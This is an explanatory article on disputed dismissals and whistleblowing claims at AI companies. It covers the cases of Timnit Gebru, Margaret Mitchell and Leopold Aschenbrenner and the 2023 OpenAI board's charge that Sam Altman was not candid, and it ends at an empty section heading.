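# Disputes over retaliation and whistleblowing at AI companies

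## What counts as whistleblowing, retaliation and a safety claim

Since 2020, employees of several leading AI companies have said that their employers dismissed, silenced or threatened them for raising safety concerns. The companies have usually given other reasons. The main disputes involve Google, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and xAI (which Elon Musk founded). All four are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general AI models.

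A safety claim is a company's public statement about how it tests, monitors or limits the risks of its models, such as a published promise to run certain tests before every release. Outsiders can check few of these claims themselves and depend on what companies and their employees disclose, so the disputes matter to them too. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that developers deliberately release most of what anyone learns about their practices, and that employees disclose information only in exceptional circumstances. They cite a 2024 index of openness in which 14 major developers averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about their efforts to reduce those risks.

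Outside evaluators are independent organisations that a company lets examine its models or safety practices, but the company decides how much they see and sometimes what they may publish. The remaining check on the company's safety claims is its staff. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at 30 well-known whistleblowers across 15 industries and found that at least 90% worked for the organisation they reported. A developer that punishes an employee for contradicting a safety claim removes one of the few checks on that claim. It may also create a chilling effect, in which other people stay silent because they fear the same treatment.

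The employee may still be wrong. Companies dismiss people for ordinary reasons, and some of those people will have complained about something beforehand. Like a false safety claim, a false charge of retaliation misleads the public about safety.

### The basic terms

A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it. For example, a tester is a whistleblower if they tell the company's board that a model went on sale before its safety tests had finished.

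A protected disclosure is narrower than whistleblowing in the ordinary sense. It is a report for which the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. A warehouse worker who tells a federal inspector about a hazard on the shop floor has made a protected disclosure, but the tester may not have. Bommasani and colleagues point out that many existing protections cover only reports of lawbreaking, while releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may be dangerous without breaking any law.

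An adverse action is a harm that an employer imposes, such as dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or moving a researcher off the project she built. To decide whether an action qualifies, American agencies ask whether it would discourage a reasonable employee from speaking up. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal discrimination law, gives examples in its *Enforcement Guidance on Retaliation and Related Issues* (2016). A supervisor leaving someone out of a single casual lunch is too trivial to count, but excluding that person from a regular weekly lunch for the whole unit might count. Disparaging someone in the media can also count, which matters when a company answers a critic in public.

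Retaliation is an adverse action that an employer takes because someone raised a concern, as when a manager fires a tester because she wrote to the board. Pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. In the EEOC's example, a saleswoman with a decade of excellent reviews gives a witness statement supporting a colleague's harassment complaint. Shortly after learning of the statement, her employer fires her for swapping a shift without 48 hours' notice, although managers commonly let staff swap shifts on the same day.

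### Four acts that the press often merges

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly about AI. The headline of *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an interview for the news site Axios, called him a whistleblower. *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press account published by Fortune, described him as a former researcher who had quit in alarm. "Whistleblower" suggests hidden wrongdoing and perhaps punishment, neither of which is implied by "quit".

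Employees can voice concerns in four distinct ways. Internal dissent means objecting to a manager, a safety team or the board. A report to a regulator goes to a public body with power to investigate. A leak to the press passes inside information to a reporter, usually without permission. In a public resignation, the person leaves and says why. One person often does several of these in turn. According to Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, a guide from a business-ethics group, the great majority of employees who report a bad practice tell someone inside the company. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, half made their first report internally, and at least 83% had gone outside by the last report. The two sources probably differ because Beri and Baker's list covers notable whistleblowers, which leaves out complaints that a company settles quietly.

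A case from outside AI shows why the differences matter. *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company* (2011), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concerned two auditors who joined Boeing in January 2007. They worked in a group that checked the computer controls behind the company's financial reporting. From February they complained to management about what they saw as pressure to give passing grades, and about outside contractors who helped both to design and to audit the controls. A newspaper reporter approached them in April, and neither man answered at first. One of them talked to her in May. The other sent her internal emails and documents in July, after a performance review he thought unfair, and the newspaper published its story that month. Boeing had been monitoring their computers and email, and in the autumn it dismissed both for releasing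 company information without approval. They filed complaints with a federal agency only after they were dismissed.

The auditors lost. They relied on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers reports about fraud at public companies. The judges held that the provision in question protects reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors, but not leaks to the media. The same court noted that a different statute does protect government employees who go to the press. In its manual for investigators, the federal workplace-safety agency OSHA treats talking to the media about an unsafe workplace as potentially protected. Whether the law protects a fired whistleblower therefore depends on what he disclosed, to whom, and under which statute.

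Public resignation differs from the other cases because the employer has usually done nothing to the person yet. The exception is what lawyers call constructive discharge, where an employer responds to a complaint by making the job so unpleasant that a reasonable person would feel forced to quit. Someone who resigns and publishes a warning may also be giving an opinion about where the industry is heading, with no particular misconduct to report. Such a warning can be worth hearing, but it gives outsiders less to check.

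### Jobs, shares and secrets

Most of these disputes arise in California, under employment terms that make them hard for outsiders to judge. At-will employment is the default in the United States. Under the California Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024), either side may end a job of no fixed length at any time, on notice to the other. The employer doesn't need a good reason, but it can't dismiss someone for an illegal one. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, warns employers in *May I fire someone based on at-will status?* that at-will status alone offers no protection against most wrongful-termination suits or retaliation charges. Since a company may lawfully dismiss someone for a weak reason, or for none, a weak reason is only modest evidence that it is hiding an illegal one.

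Frontier developers pay staff largely in equity, meaning shares or similar units whose value rises and falls with the company's, so employees who speak up have more to lose. Even vested equity, which the employee has fully earned, can be hard to sell without the company's cooperation if the company is private. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, names the loss of equity as a form of retaliation that keeps staff from telling the government about dangerous activity. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes a rising company valuation as a collective reward that can lead employees to censor themselves. A safety complaint that delays a release also costs the employee's friends at the company money, and the field is small enough that those friends may later be colleagues at the employee's next job.

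Equity makes the public accounts of these cases harder to interpret. Mills reported that Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. That sacrifice makes his sincerity easier to believe, but the loss would count as an adverse action only if the company had imposed it, and as retaliation only if it did so because of what he said.

Staff also sign confidentiality agreements, which can be very broad. Boeing's policy, for example, presumed that all its non-public information was proprietary, confidential or a trade secret. Under such a rule, telling an outsider almost anything useful is a breach. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* raises the same worry about employees who talk to outside reviewers, even when the company has invited the reviewers in.

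Frontier AI developers have secrets worth guarding. Rivals would like their training methods, and foreign intelligence services would like their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it. Bommasani and colleagues treat theft of weights by insiders as a danger alongside theft by outsiders. But Katyal (2019), in the law review article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that trade secrecy blocks scrutiny of algorithms that harm people, and that protecting whistleblowers is a way around it because insiders know so much more than the public. Both points hold, so it is difficult to assess a company's claim that it dismissed an employee for leaking confidential information. The leak may be the true reason and a serious one, but it is also the reason most readily available to a company that wants to be rid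 of a critic.

### Three questions in every retaliation claim

The EEOC breaks a retaliation claim into three elements: the person raised a concern of a kind the law protects, the employer materially harmed them, and the employer did so because they raised the concern. The EEOC wrote its guidance for discrimination complaints, but the structure is general. OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) gives nearly the same list for the 25 whistleblower statutes the agency enforces. It adds that the employer knew or suspected what the person had done, which is part of the third element because a manager cannot punish someone for a complaint she has never heard of.

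An employee claiming retaliation does not have to show that the original concern was correct. Under the EEOC's rules, a reasonable, good-faith belief is generally enough, even if the conduct turns out to have been lawful. An employee who was right about the danger can still lose, as may have happened at Boeing, where the ruling against the auditors was based on whom they told and did not decide whether the controls were sound.

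The first two questions can usually be answered from records, such as an email to the board or the date of a dismissal. The third is usually the one in dispute, because it depends on what a few managers were thinking, which they seldom write down. Investigators therefore rely on circumstantial evidence, including how soon the harm followed the complaint, any hostile remarks, whether the company punished other people for the same offence, and whether its explanation has changed. Even a false explanation isn't conclusive, because, as the EEOC notes, an employer may lie to cover up something merely embarrassing.

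The timing of a dismissal is the evidence the public sees most often, but it is weaker than it looks. Someone who raises concerns every month will have raised one shortly before being dismissed, whatever the cause. An employee who senses that dismissal is coming also has a motive to file a complaint first. The sequence of events helps to distinguish these cases from retaliation. In one of the EEOC's examples, managers admit to being "mad" at a worker for filing a discrimination charge, but she still loses because she had repeatedly broken safety rules and had been warned before the charge that she could lose her job over it. The test there is whether she would have been dismissed anyway. Many of the statutes that OSHA enforces set a lower bar, under which the complaint need only have contributed to the decision, and California has its own rule on who must prove what. Under all of these rules,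 the employee has to make the first showing.

Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57–67% of their cases, but they warn that their sample includes only famous whistleblowers whose reports succeeded. Retaliation is part of what makes a case famous, so the true rate among all employees who raise concerns could be much lower. The figure shows that retaliation is common enough to take seriously, but it is an unreliable base rate for new disputes and can't establish whether a particular company retaliated.

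### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence in these disputes, from weakest to strongest, consists of unsworn posts, company statements, documents from the time, sworn testimony, independent reviews and court findings.

An unsworn statement, such as a social media post or an interview, records what a person alleges and when they first alleged it. Often people learn of the dispute only through such a statement. It can be good evidence of what the person saw but poor evidence of why a manager acted. The person's motive is a bad guide to whether the statement is accurate. Beri and Baker judged that at least a third of their whistleblowers held a grudge and at least 87% had moral reasons, so many had both.

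A company's statement about a dismissal is only slightly stronger evidence than the dismissed employee's account. The company knows why it acted, which the employee may not, but it has as much at stake, and its spokesperson isn't under oath either. A statement is useful mainly because it commits the company to a reason. If the company later gives a different reason in court or to an agency, the change becomes evidence of pretext unless new facts explain it.

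Emails, performance reviews, chat logs and minutes from the time are much stronger evidence. They can show who knew about a complaint and whether criticism of someone's work began before or after it. Occasionally a single document settles the dispute, as when a manager writes in the termination letter that the complaint was the reason. More often, each side releases only the pages that help it, and a manager who expects a lawsuit can word the records carefully.

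A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and the other side's lawyers can usually question a witness who testifies at a deposition or trial. A written declaration is also made under oath, but without that questioning. Neither the oath nor the questioning prevents honest mistakes, such as misjudging someone else's motive.

In an independent review, someone outside the dispute examines both sides' evidence. Its value depends on who chose and paid the reviewer, what the reviewer could see, and whether the full findings were published. Government investigations also count as independent reviews, but they have limits. OSHA's guidance to its investigators says they need only reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred, which is a somewhat lower standard than the one at a hearing, and that they don't have to resolve every conflict between witnesses.

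A court's findings after a trial are the strongest evidence, because each side has tested the other's witnesses and a judge or jury has decided whom to believe. Few disputes get that far. A complaint that opens a lawsuit contains only allegations, and a settlement usually ends the case without a finding. Rulings made without a trial are easy to misread. The Ninth Circuit's opinion describes the pressure on Boeing's auditors in some detail, but nobody had yet decided whether those facts were true. Boeing had won without a trial, so the judges had to set out the facts in the light most favourable to the two auditors, as they explain in a footnote.

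## Earlier disputed dismissals at Google and OpenAI, 2020 to 2024

Google parted with both leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. All three had criticised their employer beforehand, and each time the company attributed the departure to something other than the criticism. The public evidence consists mostly of leaked emails, company statements and interviews, none of it given under oath.

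### Timnit Gebru, Google, December 2020

Gebru became known for research showing that facial-recognition software is less accurate on women and people of colour. In 2020 she wrote a paper about large language models with colleagues at Google and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. These models are trained on vast amounts of text and now power chatbots. Google was then already using one, BERT, in its search engine.

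Bender gave a draft of the paper to MIT Technology Review, which published *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). The draft's four main warnings were that training language models uses a great deal of electricity, that nobody can properly check so much internet text for racist and sexist material, that effort spent on imitating language is lost to research on machines that might understand it, and that people can use the models' fluent output to mislead others. Simonite reported in Wired that many AI researchers who read the draft found little in it to dispute (*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, 2021).

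In late November, after the paper had been submitted to a conference, Google executive Megan Kacholia called Gebru into a video meeting. By Gebru's account, Kacholia told her to retract the paper, or remove her name and those of several colleagues, by the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia then gave Gebru's manager a list of objections that he could read aloud to her but not send. According to Gebru's memory and notes, the reviewers thought the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper. In her next email, Kacholia asked Gebru to confirm that she would withdraw the paper or remove its links to Google.

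On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for later papers. Otherwise she would leave after taking time to steady her team. The other went to an internal mailing list for women in Google Brain, the company's main AI lab. She told them to stop writing documents about diversity, saying this made no difference, and accused Google of silencing marginalised people.

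Kacholia rejected the deal the next day. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, adding that parts of the mailing-list email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru learned of this when one of her staff messaged to ask whether she had resigned.

Both sides agree on the outline of that exchange. Fortune (2020) reported that Gebru told Bloomberg she had said she would resign after a transition if Google did not address her concerns. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the company accepted her decision to resign, but Gebru said Google had fired her.

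Gebru's email gives Google some support, because she said she would leave unless certain conditions were met. But she had proposed to leave later, on a date to be agreed, and Google chose an earlier one. Kacholia also cited Gebru's conduct, which a company doesn't need to do if it is simply accepting a resignation. The fairest description is probably that Gebru made a conditional offer to resign and Google used it to dismiss her sooner. The full text of her email to Kacholia would show how firm the offer was.

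Kacholia's complaint about the mailing-list email raises a separate problem for Google. In that email Gebru objected to how the company treated women and Black employees, and discrimination complaints are the kind that federal law most clearly protects. Dean answered that Gebru had told hundreds of people to stop work on critical diversity programmes, which a company might reasonably not want from a manager. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces both her email and his. She did tell colleagues to stop writing documents, but she also urged them to press for accountability among leaders and to look for pressure from outside, so Dean's summary is harsher than her text.

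The other dispute is about the paper. Dean wrote that Google requires two weeks to review a paper and that the authors had shared this one only a day before the deadline. By his account, someone approved the submission, and the paper went to the conference before reviewers had responded. He also said it fell short on quality because it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the public-relations and policy staff about the paper before she began it, had sent it to more than 30 researchers, and in two months had heard nothing from those staff except requests for updates. Both accounts could be true, since she may have consulted widely and still filed the formal request late.

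His point about quality is weaker. The draft had 128 references and did mention work on shrinking models and on measuring their bias, though the authors judged that work insufficient. Measuring bias isn't the same as reducing it, so part of his objection may still hold. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for how well they covered the literature. The conference published a version in 2021. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* lists the paper's authors as Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell. The authors may have improved the paper before publication, but gaps in a literature review are normally a reason to revise a paper, and Gebru had asked how to revise it.

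Google's review log would show when the authors submitted the paper, who approved it and how many other papers had passed review at a day's notice. The list of objections that her manager read aloud would show whether the reviewers were worried about the scholarship or about the company's products. Worry about the products would explain the order to withdraw the paper better than it would explain the dismissal, because a company can refuse to put its name to research without firing the researcher.

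More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a protest letter by 4 December. No Tech For Tyrants, a campaign group, later put the totals at 2,695 and 4,302. The signatures show how much trust Google had lost among its staff, but few of the signers could have known first-hand why the company acted.

Google finished an internal inquiry in February 2021 and declined to say what it had found. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reported that the company promised to tie senior executives' pay partly to diversity goals and to streamline its process for publishing research. It also promised new procedures for sensitive departures, including a review by human resources, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. Dean told staff that Google should have handled the matter with more sensitivity and that he was sorry, but NDTV noted that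 he did not apologise to Gebru directly. He also did not apologise for the decision itself. Gebru responded, in comments quoted in The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021), that Google now planned to do some of what it had fired her for requesting and had held nobody accountable.

### Margaret Mitchell, Google, February 2021

Google fired Mitchell on the day it announced those changes. She had started the Ethical AI team, co-written the disputed paper, and publicly criticised the company for dismissing Gebru. She had also objected to Google's new "sensitive topics" review. Google introduced it in 2020 to keep research papers from causing legal or regulatory trouble, according to a Reuters report in The Business Standard, *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*.

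After Gebru left, Mitchell wrote a script to search her own work email. Simonite's sources inside Google said it retrieved notes she had kept about incidents she considered discriminatory. A source told Axios that she was looking for examples of how Google had treated Gebru. Google began an investigation on 19 January, said she had set off an internal security system, and locked her out of her account. It accused her of downloading many files and sharing them outside the company.

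A month later Google announced that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies several times. Its statement in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) said the violations included "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees", meaning that she had moved them out of a protected system. Google said that investigators and a review committee had recommended discipline. A company lawyer and a research director told her team at a meeting called at short notice, and gave little explanation, according to one person familiar with the meeting.

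Mitchell's supporters replied mainly by attacking Google's motives. Alex Hanna, a colleague on the team, called the company's statements a "smear campaign" against Mitchell and Gebru. Gebru wrote in a tweet reproduced by TNW (2021) that Google had locked Mitchell out for five weeks and then dismissed her by an email to her personal address. Mitchell told VentureBeat that she was "confused and hurting" but declined to comment further. None of the three denied in these statements that Mitchell had copied files.

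Both sides roughly agree that Mitchell used a program to collect material from her work account, and that Google then suspended and fired her. Her side's sources and Google's spokespeople could be describing some of the same files, since a dossier on how managers treated a colleague would naturally contain other employees' private data. The "business-sensitive documents" are harder to explain that way. It remains unclear what those documents were, whether they reached anyone outside Google, and whether Google would have fired an employee who copied them but had no history of criticizing the company.

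A security log listing each file and where it went would be enough to answer the first two questions. The committee's written recommendation, read alongside its recommendations in similar cases, would help greatly in answering the third. Google published neither, and the reviewers it relied on worked within its own disciplinary process.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, OpenAI, April 2024

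In April 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers for alleged leaks. One was Aschenbrenner, who had joined in 2023 to work on superalignment, a project to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. The other was Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the same team before moving to research on reasoning, according to Silicon UK. The dismissals followed an internal investigation.

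At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew what the two men had allegedly leaked. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* suggested a link to Q*, an OpenAI reasoning project that had already leaked, but mainly because the men's research fields seemed to fit the project.

Aschenbrenner gave his side in June 2024 in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with his friend, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments stealing its model weights or key methods. He showed it to a few colleagues and leaders, who mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that management was very unhappy about this. He said HR gave him an official warning for sharing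 the memo with the board, and an HR employee told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated chief executive Sam Altman. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who did not sign a staff letter calling on the board to resign. Some months later a company lawyer questioned him about his views on AI and government, his and his team's loyalty to the company, and his actions during the board crisis. OpenAI then searched everything he had written on its systems and found what it called a leak.

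By his account, the document set out ideas about safety and security on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people in every area. He had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. It linked to internal slides, which outsiders could not open. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* supports him on this point, noting that OpenAI had already announced that it wanted to solve the control problem within four years. He said OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming, because he could not at first remember who had received the document. It also objected, he said, to how he had discussed policy with outsiders.

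His most serious claim is that OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning". When Patel pressed him, he explained that the company meant the earlier HR warning. By this account, a first offender would have received a warning for the leak, but he was dismissed because he had already been warned.

Companies often punish a second offence more severely, and reasonably so, but here it matters what the first offence was. If HR warned Aschenbrenner for telling the board about a security weakness, then on his account he would have kept his job had he not told the board, and his disclosure was a cause of his dismissal even if the leak was real. The case against OpenAI is much weaker if HR warned him about something else, such as his manner. He conceded that he had not always been diplomatic, and one OpenAI researcher told Goldman (2025), for a Fortune profile,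 that he antagonised his superiors "to a degree I found alarming".

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised "and this did not lead to his separation", according to a New York Times report carried by The Star, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). She also said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. OpenAI did not address the HR warning, or what its staff had told him when they fired him, in the statements that Goldman and The Star quote.

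In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete, the leak was at best a pretext for the dismissal. He cautioned that this was only one side of the story. He also wrote that OpenAI had not responded, although it had given Business Insider a denial, which NDTV reported.

Part of the disagreement may come from the two sides referring to different security incidents. The Times linked Aschenbrenner's memo to a breach in early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. Bourgeois replied that the company had dealt with that breach and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined, as Silicon UK reported in *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*. But Aschenbrenner said the incident he meant happened a few weeks after he wrote his memo, when he was already an employee. According to a footnote to Patel's transcript,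 an item once linked there was not the incident in question. If Aschenbrenner meant a different incident, Bourgeois's reply about dates does not contradict his account.

Both sides agree that he raised security concerns with the board and that OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was a leak. He admits sharing the document, but the two sides disagree about whether its contents were confidential and whether the memo played any part in his firing. The copy that the three researchers received would largely settle the first question. The best evidence on the second would be the written HR warning and any notes from the dismissal meeting.

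Goldman also reports an unrelated allegation from two people who said they had heard Aschenbrenner reveal at a party how many specialised chips OpenAI had. Aschenbrenner and the executive he supposedly told both deny it. OpenAI did not give this as a reason for firing him, so even if true, it would suggest only that he was careless with secrets.

His first shares were also close to vesting. OpenAI offered him equity worth nearly a million dollars if he signed an exit agreement, and he refused. Mowshowitz finds the timing suspicious, though it could equally be a coincidence. The timing would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had regularly dismissed people just before their first shares vested.

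Izmailov's case could help explain Aschenbrenner's, but almost nothing about it is public. Reporters described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had helped remove Altman, and mentioned no complaint by Izmailov. If OpenAI fired an uncontroversial researcher for a similar leak at the same time, that would suggest it was enforcing its rules generally, whereas a much more serious offence by Izmailov would make Aschenbrenner's punishment look harsh. The findings of the internal investigation would show whether the two offences were similar.

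### Information rules and known critics

In all three cases, the company enforced a rule about handling information against someone it already knew as a critic. Google faulted Gebru for sending out a paper before the company had finished reviewing it, although Kacholia also cited Gebru's conduct as a manager in her email. Google accused Mitchell of taking files, and OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of sharing a document.

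Many employees break rules as broad as these. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees have shared an internal document without permission, and managers who want to retaliate order a search of the ten people who have annoyed them most. They can expect to find about two who broke the rule. The company can truthfully say it fired them for leaking, but it would never have caught them if they had kept quiet, and the other 198 or so who shared documents keep their jobs.

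Even-handed enforcement can produce similar results. Critics have more reason than most employees to copy or share documents, since they ask outsiders to check their arguments and gather evidence for complaints. If they break the rules twice as often as their colleagues and the company monitors everyone equally, it will catch them at twice the rate without singling anyone out. The press also gives more coverage to the firing of a known critic, so ordinary dismissals for leaking mostly go unreported. The rules also have a real purpose. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI defended them when he objected to the Right to Warn letter of June 2024, in which current and former AI employees asked for freedom to raise concerns. He argued that staff had always been able to talk publicly about the dangers of AI, provided they did not share confidential information.

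How a company found a breach can help show whether a dismissal was retaliation. An automatic alarm, such as the one Google says Mitchell set off, goes off regardless of an employee's opinions, though managers still choose the penalty. A search that follows questions about loyalty, as Aschenbrenner describes, looks much more like an attempt to find a reason for firing someone. The treatment of other employees who did the same thing is even better evidence. In Gebru's case, this evidence is Le Roux's remark about how reviewers handled his papers. Aschenbrenner says that colleagues shared safety ideas with outsiders all the time, and that a few dozen former colleagues were astonished at his firing. These are recollections from people sympathetic to the critics. Google and OpenAI have the disciplinary records that could confirm or refute them, and similar records would help in judging OpenAI's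 dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

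## Whether OpenAI's chief executive misled his board

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to rehire him the following Tuesday. Unlike in the Google cases, the accusers were directors with the power to dismiss, and the person they dismissed ran the company. The dispute still matters for staff, because an employee who thinks the chief executive is making a false safety claim can go over his head only to the board, and directors who get inaccurate information from him can't do much with the complaint.

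Accounts of the crisis tend to merge three claims: that Altman was not candid with directors, that he punished critics, and that safety suffered. Each needs its own evidence, because a chief executive could hide an investment fund from his board without weakening any safety tests, or cut safety research openly.

### One sentence from the board

The board announced that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", according to DW's *Sam Altman* (2023). It said this had hindered the directors' work but gave no examples. Four directors supported the decision: Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. All four knew first-hand what Altman had told them, but their statement was unsworn and contained nothing an outsider could check.

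Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then signed the letter calling on the board to resign, and many threatened to quit. Like the signers of the Google protest letter, few of them could have known the facts first-hand. They also had money at stake, since executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and employees would then have lost their equity. Even Sutskever, who had just accused Altman in writing of lying, signed a letter supporting his return, as Fortune (2026) reported from his later testimony.

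Employees had to weigh an obvious loss against a charge that the board would not explain. McCauley later testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup." Her testimony on this point was hearsay. By Sutskever's account, Toner told the executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That view is defensible for a nonprofit whose stated duty is to humanity, but her statement did not explain to the executives what Altman had done.

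The directors had some reason to keep their evidence secret. Much of it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom they had just made interim chief executive, and publishing it would probably have exposed her. Their silence doesn't show that the charge was false, but it meant they lost the argument before anyone outside the boardroom had heard it.

### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine Altman's dismissal. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published the committee's summary of the findings, and Altman rejoined the board.

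Some of WilmerHale's findings favour the old directors. The firm concluded that their public statement accurately described their decision and their reasons, and that they had acted within their discretion. Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the review found the directors had acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero of the Associated Press. If so, the directors really had stopped trusting Altman, and their complaint about his candour was not a pretext.

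Other findings by WilmerHale favour Altman. The firm found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer the concerns. That is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the board's announcement. The firm also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board declared its full confidence in him and Brockman.

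But the summary leaves out whether Altman had told the directors the truth. "Loss of trust" describes what the directors felt, and they could have felt it because he lied or because they misread him. A finding that his conduct didn't require dismissal doesn't rule out serious misconduct either. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quotes a statement in which Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

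The review was only partly independent. WilmerHale had no part in the original dispute, but it worked for a committee of the board that took over when Altman returned, and that board had an interest in ending the crisis. As a private law firm, it also couldn't compel anyone to testify. Outsiders have only a summary, which doesn't show which of Altman's statements the lawyers examined or what he said about them. Sutskever later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Larry Summers, the two committee members he was asked about, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

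### Toner's examples

Toner gave the first detailed account from the old board in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said Altman had withheld information from the directors for years and had in some cases lied to them outright. Fortune (2024) quoted her best-known example: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter."

She gave two more examples, reproduced in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member): We learned about ChatGPT*. She said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. He had also, she said, given directors inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes. She said she had other examples that she could not share.

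Toner was not under oath. She had lost her board seat and had her reputation to defend after a dismissal that went badly, so she had reason to make the case against Altman look strong. But she knew first-hand what he had not told her. Her ChatGPT example is probably accurate, but it shows an omission rather than a lie. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free research preview, and managers may not have expected it to matter enough to tell the board. The fund is more serious because, by her account, he was claiming to have no financial interest. Board minutes and directors' disclosure forms would show what he declared.

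Taylor and Summers answered that the WilmerHale review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. But her complaint was mostly about what Altman had told his own directors, which their reply didn't address. The summary of the review rules out several motives for the dismissal, including worries about product safety, finances, and what OpenAI told investors, customers and business partners, but it doesn't rule out worries about what Altman told the board.

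### Sutskever's memo and deposition

*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contains excerpts from Sutskever's testimony on 1 October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever said that after talking to the three independent directors, he wrote them a 52-page memo at their request. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

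The memo was written at the time of the dispute, but its sources are weak. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo claimed that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also repeated a claim, also from Murati, that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't checked this with Brockman, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

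He did not retract the memo, but he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that a second-hand report should lead to further investigation. The memo had suggested that the directors talk to several named people, and he didn't know whether anyone had done so. He thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced.

At least one charge was first-hand. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever took this as lying, though an executive who tells two rivals what each wants to hear may instead be putting off a decision.

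Sutskever had conflicting interests. He still held a stake in OpenAI, which had grown since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him a reason to go easy on it, but he had also founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman, so his memo is best read as a one-sided argument for removing him. None of this makes the memo false, but he had time to check its claims more thoroughly.

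### What the jury decided in Musk v. OpenAI

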